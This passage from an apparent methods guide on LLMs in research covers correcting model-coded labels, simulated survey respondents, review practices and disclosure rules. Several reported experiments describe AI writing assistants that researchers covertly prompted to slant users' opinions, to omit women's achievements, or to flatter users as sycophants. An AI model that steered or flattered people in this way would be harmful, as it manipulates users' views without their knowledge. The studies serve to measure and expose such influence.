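When Baumann and colleagues tried such corrections on their tasks, false positives fell sharply, in some cases to the intended 5%. Mixing uncorrected model labels with hand labels had given false positive rates of 30 to 38%. But the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since uncorrected labels find more real differences partly by finding more differences of every kind. Surprisingly, 1,000 hand labels alone did better on average than any method that used a model.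 In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the hand labels alone, but estimating it from a small sample may add enough noise to cancel the gain. A team can check this for its own data by comparing the standard error of the corrected estimate with that of the estimate from hand labels alone. If the corrected one is hardly smaller, the model's labels add complexity with little benefit.

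### When the human labels are wrong too

Both methods move the estimate towards what the human coders would have found, even if the coders are wrong. Suppose the Dholuo coders overlook one complaint in five because women phrase them politely, and the Swahili coders overlook none. The corrected rates would be 24% and 30%, so the six-point gap would return despite the validation sample.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, deal with this by adding a second layer of correction. Experts review a random subset of the hand-labelled texts, and the team uses their rulings to correct for the coders' errors before using the coders' labels to correct for the model's. Suppose experts re-examine 100 of the 400 Dholuo answers and find 30 complaints where the coders had marked 24. Each re-examined answer represents four in the sample, so the six extra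 complaints add 24 to the coders' total, raising it from 96 to 120, or 30% of the sample.

The team can send the experts a larger share of the answers on which two coders disagree. It must also send some on which they agree, because two people can make the same mistake. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, Chew and Williams found that this approach made the typical error 10 to 17% smaller than using the expert rulings alone, provided the ordinary coders' labels were somewhat informative.

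The method treats the expert ruling as correct by definition. If the experts are clinicians from Nairobi who don't recognise a polite Dholuo formula as a complaint, more statistics will not correct their mistake. Someone who knows how women in the region complain has to write the coding rules.

### When there is no validation sample

Sometimes nobody can label a sample, because the texts are confidential or deleted, or because the person with doubts is a reviewer who has only the published percentages. Quantitative bias analysis, a method epidemiologists use for unreliable diagnoses, is a way to calculate how large the errors would have to be to change the conclusion.

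Rearranging the earlier formula gives the true rate that a reported rate implies:

p = (reported rate − f)/(s − f).

A reviewer who sees 30.5% and 24.5% can try other values for s, the share of complaints the model detects, and f, its false positive rate. The table assumes that s is 90% in Swahili and f is 5% in both languages, so the corrected Swahili rate is 30% throughout.

| Complaints detected in Dholuo | Implied Dholuo rate | Implied gap |
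|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.9% | 7.1 points |
| 80% | 26.0% | 4.0 points |
| 75% | 27.9% | 2.1 points |
| 70% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 65% | 32.5% | −2.5 points |

With 2,000 answers per region, the gap loses statistical significance once detection in Dholuo falls to about 78%, and it disappears at 70%. False positives could also overturn the finding. If the model detected 90% of complaints in both languages, false positive rates of 13% in Swahili and 5% in Dholuo would be enough.

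The next step is to judge whether such errors are plausible. In the Kenyan pilot test, the model detected 35 of 50 complaints in Dholuo, which is compatible with a true detection rate of about 57% to 83%. That range includes 70%, so the team cannot claim a difference between the regions on this evidence. Without a pilot, researchers have to estimate the range from tests of a similar model on a similar language, and they should make it wide.

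A more elaborate version draws error rates at random from the plausible ranges and recalculates the gap thousands of times. If the detection rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 85 to 95% in Swahili and from 65 to 90% in Dholuo, the gap vanishes or reverses in 20% of draws, even before allowing for sampling error. That 20% depends heavily on the chosen ranges, which are partly guesswork. It is easier to defend a statement of the tipping point, such as "The difference disappears if the model detects 90% of complaints in Swahili and 70% in Dholuo." Readers who know more about the model or the languages can judge whether those rates are plausible.

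### Simulated respondents

Some researchers go beyond labelling and have the model answer survey questions itself. They prompt it to reply as, for example, a 40-year-old farmer with primary schooling, repeat this with hundreds of invented people, and analyse the replies as a survey. A person can check a model's label by reading the same text, but an invented farmer has no real opinion to compare with the reply, so researchers can only test whether the replies as a whole resemble those of real people.

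Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson ran that test in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities, such as "Black woman", "Generation Z" and "person with impaired vision". Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered in the same roles.

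The models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to the group's own answers. When models were asked what life is like in America in the role of a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in that role, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text rarely states its author's identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by people who aren't blind. Using names associated with Black Americans instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" usually produced answers closer to those of Black participants. The effect did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic.

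The models' answers were also less varied than people's. When Wang and colleagues sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, GPT-4's tended to fall into only three. Even at a temperature of 1.4, when GPT-4 was writing nonsense, its answers varied less in meaning than people's did.

Too little variation in model output can mislead researchers even when the average is right. In 2023, researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the age, income, party and other traits of 7,530 real respondents to a US election survey and asked how warmly each would feel towards various groups. The average simulated answers were close to the real ones, but they varied much less, and 48% of the regression coefficients linking traits to feelings differed significantly from those in the real data. For one planned comparison of party hostility, the simulated answers implied that 33 respondents would be enough. The effect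 size and spread in the real survey imply about 300, so a study planned from the simulation would have been far too small to detect the effect.

Newer methods bring simulated survey answers closer to real ones. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real people's answers to World Values Survey questions into short descriptions of each person's values. They then had models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash answer other questions in those roles. For most combinations of model and country, this predicted national averages more accurately than prompts that gave a country or demographic traits. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably appear rarely in training text.

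The answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities. If the model gives option k, with value rₖ, a probability pₖ, the new probability is proportional to

pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ).

A T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β then restores the original average. For example, suppose the model gives probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64% on a three-point scale, for an average of 2.60. Setting T = 2 alone changes them to 13%, 36% and 51% and lowers the average to 2.38. Adding β changes them to 6%, 28% and 66%, which restores the average of 2.60 with slightly more spread than at first. When T was chosen using other survey questions, the spread of answers came much closer to that of real respondents.

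This method needs a real survey of the population first, so it can extend a survey to new questions but not replace one. Abels and colleagues tested it on ten countries and one much-studied survey, and they do not claim that it predicts individuals. Matching the spread of answers to each question also doesn't guarantee the right relationships between questions, which most regressions estimate.

The wording of a prompt can also lead to missing answers. In the comparison of country prompts described earlier, Wedgwood and colleagues got usable answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash on only 79% of questions when they asked it to predict what someone from a country would say. If a model mostly avoids sensitive questions, the missing answers will not be a random selection.

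### What simulated respondents can be used for

PPI also works here, with real respondents as the validation sample, but the gains so far are small. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 human decisions. The gains are small mostly because people are hard to predict. With unlimited simulated answers, PPI multiplies the effective sample size by up to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the model's answers and people's. A correlation of 0.7, about what the model achieves on the Dholuo labels, nearly doubles the effective sample size, while a correlation of 0.35 increases it by only 14%.

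Simulated answers are better used in pilot work, because a real study follows and they never become evidence. Despite their findings, Wang and colleagues accept that models may supplement people in such cases, or when the questions would distress participants. The Kenyan team could run 200 simulated respondents through its questionnaire to check whether a "no" at question 4 wrongly skips question 5, whether the analysis code runs, and which answers to an open question its coding categories fail to cover. None of these checks requires the model to represent rural women's views accurately. When a team only needs a wide range of answers, it can use personas with random hobbies and habits. In Wang and colleagues' tests, these gave as much variety as demographic labels did, with less risk of caricature.

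Using simulations to choose which hypotheses to test is riskier. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, the simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which ten are right. At those rates, the simulation would support about eight of the ten right ideas and 75 of the 90 wrong ones. About one in ten of the supported ideas would be right, the same as if the team had picked at random. The two figures are upper limits and may come from different models, so another model could screen better. The team would first have to test that model on experiments with known human results, preferably ones published after the model's training data ended.

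## What human review catches and what to report

People can check a model's labels by labelling some of the same texts themselves. Generated prose has no single correct version to compare it with, so the usual advice is for authors to review it and take responsibility for it. That works only if authors notice a slant when they read one. In experiments with biased writing assistants, most people didn't notice the bias, and their opinions moved towards the side the assistant favoured.

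### How slanted suggestions change opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for or against social media. Participants who received suggestions were about twice as likely to argue the side those suggestions favored as participants who wrote alone.

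In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts, because even people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences leaned towards the assistant's side.

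Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others from the same group published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, so an author who deletes a model's sentence may still have been influenced by it.

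The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions moved towards the side GPT-4 had been set up to favour, while the control group's did not change.

These assistants were far more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot, and the surveys measured only short-term effects. A researcher probably also has firmer views on antenatal care than most people have on fracking. The experiments show that writers can miss a slant, but not how often an expert author would miss one from an ordinary model.

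### Do warnings help?

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither step reduced the shift (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

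Later explanations also had little effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which people chose a book while chatting with an AI. After a debriefing message, the share who kept their book fell by only one to five percentage points, depending on the version of the chat. Some people may have kept the book because they liked it.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. A label saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Labels warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust, but did not reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

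The paper's title is a little too strong, though, because the results rule out a large benefit from the labels but not a small one. The two explicit labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with confidence intervals extending to reductions of about 0.2. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, which the paper reports as a real change.

One intervention did change how people wrote. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 Indian and American participants did tasks from Agarwal and colleagues' study of autocomplete. Some first saw a chart of the AI's "values", taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions. The model wrote 24% of the average essay in this group, compared with 36% in the group that saw no chart.

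Two other groups answered the survey themselves first, then saw the AI's values either alone or next to their own. Their reliance on the AI fell less, and the drop was not statistically significant. The average reduction across all three groups was 20%. The significance test treats each person's two essays as independent, which makes the main result look more certain than it is. The study measured only how much text came from the model, not whether the finished essays were less slanted or opinions changed. A chart like this might persuade an author to write more of a draft, but someone still needs to check what the draft says.

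### Why an omission is harder to notice than an error

A reader can catch a wrong number in a draft by looking it up. When a draft leaves out an explanation, the surrounding text may still be true, so the reader has to recall the explanation unprompted to notice that it is missing.

Writing with a model makes that less likely. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions. Participants stopped asking themselves what they thought and started asking whether they agreed with the model's suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could judge only the ideas that appeared on the screen.

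Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with about four times the odds of writing about it. Some of that association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, since the model continued whatever they had begun. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable evidence, and in it people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone.

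Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) give an example of an omission in *Contaminated Collaboration*. They gave 123 university students a short biography and asked for a career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used Llama 3.3 70B with a neutral prompt, and some used it with a hidden prompt that steered men and women towards stereotyped jobs. The table gives the average share of sentences that described the person as independent, ambitious or successful.

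| | No AI | Neutral assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays about men | 75% | 68% | 72% |
| Essays about women | 63% | 64% | 48% |

The biased assistant hardly changed the essays about men, but students who used it to write about women left out achievements that were in the biography. None of the 42 students with the biased assistant said yes when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Each had written about only one person, so they never saw what the same biography produced under a man's name, which a swap test would have shown.

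The students who wrote alone also described men as more independent and ambitious, by 12 points, so a human reviewer is not a neutral standard either.

### Who should review, and when

Authors are well placed to catch changes to their own claims and numbers because they know what they meant, but they are less likely to notice a slant they share. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant's side noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. This division is approximate because the researchers asked about prior opinions only after the task. None of these experiments asked researchers to check a draft against their sources, which should work better than reading for general impressions.

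The same two percentages are the best available evidence for using a regional or subject expert, who is more likely to start from a different position, but the evidence is indirect and 30% is still low. An expert who only reads a fluent draft may miss the same gaps as the author, which is another reason for the midwife to write her list for the coverage check before she sees the text.

A second model is inexpensive and doesn't tire, but it may miss the same errors as the first, since different models' errors tend to coincide. Suppose an author and a second reviewer each notice 30% of omissions. Together they will catch 51% (1 − 0.7²) if they miss omissions independently, but only 30% if they miss the same ones.

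A team could compare the two models' biases first. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) does this for social media posts, estimating the average bias each of several models introduces on a range of topics. It is also safer to give the second model a narrow task, such as marking which items on the midwife's list are missing from the draft, than to ask it "Is this biased?"

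Timing matters because reading the draft affects the reader. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. Doing so leaves a record of what changed, but it does not make anyone immune to the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed.

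For the Kenyan team's background section, the order could be:

| Stage | Reviewer | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone runs a prompt | Midwife and local specialist | List the explanations and studies they expect to see |
| Before reading the draft | Author | Write the main argument in a few sentences |
| After the draft | Second model | Mark which listed items are missing |
| After the draft | Author | Confirm those gaps and check each claim against its source |
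| Before submission | Regional expert who has not seen earlier versions | Read for missing positions and odd portrayals |

No study appears to have compared these three kinds of reviewer on the same texts, but a team can test its own reviewers by removing 20 important points from a text it knows to be complete and counting how many each reviewer notices. If a reviewer notices six of the 20, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 54%. If that reviewer then finds three gaps in the real draft, it probably has about ten in total, including seven the reviewer missed. This is a rough estimate, since real omissions may be harder to spot than planted ones.

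### What journals require, and what readers learn from it

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* explains that AI tools cannot be authors and that people keep full responsibility for the work. Authors must disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the manuscript, and the type of use determines where in the manuscript the disclosure goes (JournalMetrics).

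The JAMA Network updated its rules in August 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) says the rules cover when and how to disclose AI use, and explain why some uses are prohibited. Some journals specify further details. USACH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a journal policy from Chile, asks for the chatbot's name, version and model, and how the authors used it.

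Few authors seem to comply. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use when they submitted a manuscript. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 77% of biomedical papers from 2025. The figures cover different journals and periods, but that can hardly explain such a wide gap. According to RheumNow, some authors don't disclose AI use because they fear a biased review.

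Even an honest disclosure may contain no information about bias. Bhat and colleagues report that they used ChatGPT to help find related papers, and Claude and ChatGPT to refine the text. This is clear and specific, but a reader can't tell from it whether ChatGPT mostly found famous papers. To reveal a structural bias, a report has to include a test result, the baseline and the direction of the errors.

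Reporting guidelines, which list what a given type of paper should contain, come closer. This table applies the rules to the Kenyan team's main problem, a model that missed more complaints in Dholuo than in Swahili.

| Rule or guideline | What it covers | Would it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE and JAMA Network disclosure | Use of AI in a submitted manuscript | Not by itself, since it may say only that a model coded the interviews |
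| Name and version of the chatbot | Which program the authors used | No, but others could test the same version |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Medical studies that develop or evaluate LLMs | Possibly, if authors report fairness by language |
| CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI | Trials of AI interventions, and their protocols | No, because this study is not a trial of AI |
| COREQ+LLM | Qualitative research that uses LLMs | Possibly, once it is finished |

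The last of these fits interview coding best. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes the plan for it and explains that the existing AI guidelines do not cover this kind of research.

A guideline also helps only if authors follow it. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist that shows where the paper addresses each item. Including one seems to be uncommon. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found that one of the eight studies it reviewed cited TRIPOD-LLM and none gave its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to research on kidney medicine and found that few studies addressed fairness or bias.

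### A model disclosure paragraph

The Kenyan team could write the following. The model and all the figures are invented.

> We used ExampleLM 4.1 (version of 14 October 2026) from 2 to 20 November 2026, with memory and web search off. It suggested papers for the literature review, edited the English of our draft, and coded 1,000 interview answers in Swahili. A midwife wrote the vignettes without a model. All prompts were in English, and the supplement contains every prompt, setting and output. Before the main analysis, we hand-coded 125 randomly chosen answers in each language. The model detected 45 of 50 complaints about staff in Swahili and 35 of 50 in Dholuo, so people coded all the Dholuo answers. In Swahili, the model also reported complaints in 4 of the 75 answers that contained none. We corrected the Swahili complaint rate from 39.0% to 39.8% (the correction has a standard error of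 2.4 points). Four of the 30 relevant papers the model suggested were studies from East Africa, compared with 18 of 40 in our own search, and we based the review on both lists. The model's edits weakened five claims and strengthened one, and we restored the original strength of all six. We did not test whether the model's errors in Swahili vary with the woman's age, and no expert rechecked the human coding.

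The paragraph is long for an acknowledgment. If space is short, the acknowledgment can list the tools and tasks, and the test results can go in the methods section, where readers will look for them.

### Questions for a referee

A referee usually sees only the manuscript, and may not be allowed to run it through a model. The JAMA Network, for example, forbids entering manuscripts into external AI platforms, as RheumNow notes. These questions need no software:

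1. Which findings depend on model output, and would its likely errors make them too large or too small?
2. Did the authors test the same model version, prompt and language that they used in the study?
3. Do they give error rates for each group they compare, or only overall accuracy?
4. What baseline did they use, and did they choose it before they saw the output?
5. How many models and prompts did they try, and do they report the results from all of them?
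6. Who reviewed the text, what did that person know about the place or subject, and had they already read the draft when they listed what it should contain?
7. How many problems did the review find? "We carefully reviewed all output" is weak evidence if the authors give no count.
8. How large would the model's errors have to be to overturn the main finding?
9. What did the authors leave unchecked?

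If the authors can answer only some of these questions, the third and eighth matter most for a study that compares groups, and the sixth matters most for a literature review.

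## What happens across a whole literature

Referees judge manuscripts one at a time, but biases that hardly matter in one paper can change the literature when most authors in a field rely on a few similar models. Holzwarth and colleagues found that most biomedical papers now show signs of LLM use. Scholars disagree about whether the overall effect is good or bad.

The optimistic case is that LLMs make it easier for researchers who are not native English speakers to publish. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as Linguistic Equalizer?*, cite estimates that 92.5% of papers in a major index are in English although more than half of their authors are not native speakers, and that language problems make journals reject these authors' papers 2.5 times as often. Until recently, the remedies were a paid editor, an English-speaking coauthor or years abroad. An LLM does much of the same polishing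 for almost nothing. If it gets a sound study from Kisumu into a journal that would have rejected it for its grammar, the literature gains a finding, which on this view matters more than the loss of a few regional expressions.

In the pessimistic view, authors still have to sound like the dominant group to get published. When a tool helps everyone do this, the requirement looks natural and anyone who still writes differently looks careless. Models also supply explanations and references, so more people may publish while their papers become more alike. This view is compatible with the optimistic one, which is mainly about who publishes rather than what the papers contain.

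### More papers, and longer ones

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of output, covering 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers used a detection program to look for signs of LLM help in each abstract, and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that showed them. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted an LLM, adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mostly social science and law).

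The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and 89% on the other two sites. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 24% and 46%. This is the best evidence for the optimistic case, but Kusumegi and colleagues say they do not identify a causal effect. In this design, an author can become an adopter only by posting a paper, so adoption will tend to coincide with a productive period. This inflates the overall gains, but it less obviously explains the difference between regions because it affects every group.

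The same study found that good writing has become a poor guide to good research. Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with longer sentences and longer words were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among LLM-assisted papers they were less likely to. This result uses publication within about eighteen months as a rough measure of quality. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, which don't depend on that measure, showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would undo some of non-native speakers' gains.

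Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, examined all 109,393 research articles that *PLOS ONE* published from 2019 to 2025. Papers whose first author worked in a mainly English-speaking country were on average 728 words longer than other papers in 2019 and 443 words longer in 2025, a 39% smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2025, papers by African first authors grew 14.8% longer, the largest increase of any region.

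Over the study period, first authors outside English-speaking countries also became less likely to have a coauthor in one, with the share falling from 17.8% to 12.2%. The 36% drop reported in the abstract is the fall in the odds; the share fell by 31%. One possible reason is that authors no longer need a colleague to fix their English. Working without one saves time, but such a colleague may also have brought equipment, contacts or a different view of the problem.

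This study can't support a causal claim, because it did not test for AI use and the mix of authors changed. By the paper's counts, Asia's share of the articles from outside English-speaking countries rose from 51% in 2022 to 65% in 2025. If Asian teams were always less likely to have an English-speaking coauthor, this shift alone would lower the average share of papers with one. But the shift can't explain why papers got longer, since Asian papers are shorter than European ones and having more of them should have lowered the average length.

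### Whose English?

Lin and colleagues claim to have causal evidence that ChatGPT makes academic publishing fairer. They analysed 2.8 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and compared papers whose authors all had Chinese names and Chinese affiliations with papers whose authors all had English names and American or British affiliations. The outcome was a measure of varied vocabulary, which counts how many words a text runs on average before the share of distinct words drops to 0.72. The design is called difference-in-differences:

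effect = (Chinese group in 2024 − Chinese group before) − (English group in 2024 − English group before).

Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that affected both groups, such as a new fashion in abstracts. The result is the effect of ChatGPT only if the two groups would have changed equally without it. Lin and colleagues found an effect of 0.05 to 0.08, on a measure that averages about 14.6 and has a standard deviation of 2.8 in the Chinese group. The effect in preprints was 0.17 to 0.38.

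A later version of the study adds more direct evidence. When four models polished abstracts from 2020, the wording shifted in the same direction as in the published papers. LLMs therefore probably caused some of the change in vocabulary.

It doesn't follow that they made publishing more equal. The Chinese group already had the more varied vocabulary before ChatGPT, so the change widened its lead. The group had no disadvantage to remove if journals reward varied vocabulary, and the study's main measure doesn't capture other qualities journals might reward, such as clear sentences.

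In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) asked whether papers from other countries are becoming more like American ones. They converted the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million papers into embeddings and compared each with American papers from the same field and year. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if it used a word, such as "delve", that had become at least four times as common in its field between 2021 and 2024. The similarity of AI-assisted papers to American writing rose by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024, relative to other papers in the same journal and year.

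The second figure is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift was greater for teams from a single country whose language is far from English, and for papers in lower-impact journals. It persisted when the papers were compared with American papers from 2021, so it isn't just a result of Americans adopting the same chatbot vocabulary. The weak point is the grouping, because the "AI-assisted" papers before and after ChatGPT come from different kinds of author. Someone who wrote "delve" in 2021 did so unaided, while someone who wrote it in 2024 may have had help.

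This result can be read as a sign that researchers with the greatest language barrier are catching up, but it also raises the question of why catching up has to mean sounding American. Filimonovic and colleagues leave open whether the change amounts to inclusion or to deeper dependence on one standard. Sourati and colleagues found that LLM editing narrows the range of styles, which suggests that the change has a real downside, whatever its benefits.

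*Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026) presents a debate among scholars of World Englishes, the varieties of English used around the world. Maria Kuteeva points out that a novice can now ask a chatbot what reviewers usually object to, which used to be insider knowledge. But the advice reflects Anglophone conventions. Iker Erdocia accepts that the tools help early-career and multilingual researchers, but is agnostic about claims that they make publishing democratic.

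Christian Mair describes a "standardisation paradox". LLMs' formal output converges on American English, but a request for Nigerian or Jamaican English produces text full of Nigerian Pidgin or Jamaican Creole rather than the standard English that educated Nigerians and Jamaicans write. An author who wants to publish in Nigerian Standard English therefore gets either an American text or a caricature. Sender Dovchin calls the exclusion of such varieties "algorithmic colonialingualism".

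The contributors also disagree about what has happened to manuscripts. Mair sees better writing, and Dovchin has noticed no clear change. Kuteeva sends back fewer papers for proofreading and receives more submissions, but sees no improvement in the research. Kuteeva's account fits what Kusumegi and colleagues found, though all three contributors are giving personal impressions and work at institutions in the Global North. Mair adds that language may be only "the tip of an iceberg", because scholars in many countries can't get recent literature, a problem that better prose doesn't solve.

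### Who gets cited

Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, linked writing style to citations in 238,218 computer science articles from 2021 to 2025. They scored each text with Binoculars, a program that estimates how human a text seems, and divided the authors into a "Global East" and a "Global West".

Scores fell after ChatGPT's release, slightly more in the East than in the West. The results by continent show the largest fall in Africa and almost none in North America, although the paper's text describes North America's fall as one of the largest. Articles that seemed more human had fewer citations, which Khan and colleagues call a "humanness penalty". They conclude that Western authors gain more from each unit of AI adoption, but the change in the penalty did not differ significantly between the two hemispheres (p = 0.13).

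The predicted effect on citations is also tiny. In the main model, citations change by a factor of exp(−0.614 × change in score). The average score fell by 0.0038 after ChatGPT, which predicts an increase in citations of about 0.2%. Even the steepest penalty the paper reports for any group predicts an increase of less than 1%.

Khan and colleagues nonetheless argue that ChatGPT changed writing style, which in turn affected citations. This argument assumes that readers responded to human-like writing the same way before and after ChatGPT's release. Khan and colleagues tested this assumption and found that the response had changed for citations overall (p = 0.03). They found no significant change for citations between hemispheres, but that is weak evidence that the response stayed the same. They acknowledge that the method is not clean, so the results are better read as descriptive than as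 causal.

The citation network provides descriptive evidence that gives limited support to the pessimists. China, India and Nigeria became more visible, continuing a shift that in China's case began decades ago. Countries also became more likely to cite their own region. The measure of this tendency rose from 0.028 to 0.074, which is still low, since 1 would mean no citations between regions. Only 3 of 25 countries at the edge of the network moved closer to its core.

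The studies by Lin and colleagues and by Filimonovic and colleagues come closest of the five to supporting a causal claim, and that claim is about style. None of them tracks what happens to sound papers that journals would once have rejected for their English, and the optimistic case depends on that outcome.

### When reviewers guess where an author comes from

Polished English helps less if reviewers treat the polish itself as a clue. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (Lepp and Smith, 2025) analysed almost 80,000 reviews of more than 20,000 ICLR papers to see how reviewers criticise the clarity of writing. It found bias against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken. That bias weakened only slightly after ChatGPT became available, according to Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025).

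Criticism of clarity can be deserved, so a difference between countries doesn't prove prejudice. Interviews with 14 conference participants are more revealing. Reviewers said that unusual grammar had become rarer and that they had begun to read words such as "delve" as a sign that the author came from a non-English-speaking country. Some also applied stereotypes about scientists from the country they guessed. A scholar quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Linguistic snobbery’ in peer review ‘hurts new researchers’* similarly complains about reviews that judge "the colour of the language" instead of the scholarship. Fourteen interviews can't establish how common these judgments are, but they explain how the bias could persist as grammatical errors become rarer.

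Detection software can make the same mistake. ASM's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* warns that multilingual authors may be unfairly flagged because detectors rely on statistics about word choice. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher in the World Englishes debate, ran her own unaided paper through a detector and got a very high AI score. She now avoids "delve" and "underscore". An author in her position can be penalized for sounding foreign if she writes unaided, or for sounding like an LLM if she uses one.

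Models have begun to judge papers as well. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025) reports that a detection company classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. The closest large test of whether such reviewers favour rich countries found that the direction of the bias depends on the model.

In that test, *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had five models play a professor who could send an article, a dataset or a CV to only one of two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. The test paired 32 northern countries with 80 southern ones and ran each pair in both orders.

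| Model | Chose the person from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% |

The three large models mostly responded to national income. They strongly favoured people from poor countries, and the preference was weak or absent when the two countries were equally rich. When the choice was between people of different academic rank, most models preferred doctoral candidates over more senior academics, and GPT-4o did so in all but one of 1,568 decisions.

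In an earlier field experiment that AlDahoul and colleagues cite, people behaved differently from the models, granting requests for articles less often when the requester had a Nigerian or Pakistani name than when the name was German. But the models' choices depended on having to choose between requests. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request. Sharing a dataset also invites sympathy for those who have least, whereas a review is supposed to reward quality. AlDahoul and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated LLM reviewers favoured elite institutions and well-known authors. A journal that wants to use a model for screening would first have to test it by swapping affiliations on real manuscripts.

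### Gains for individuals, less variety for science

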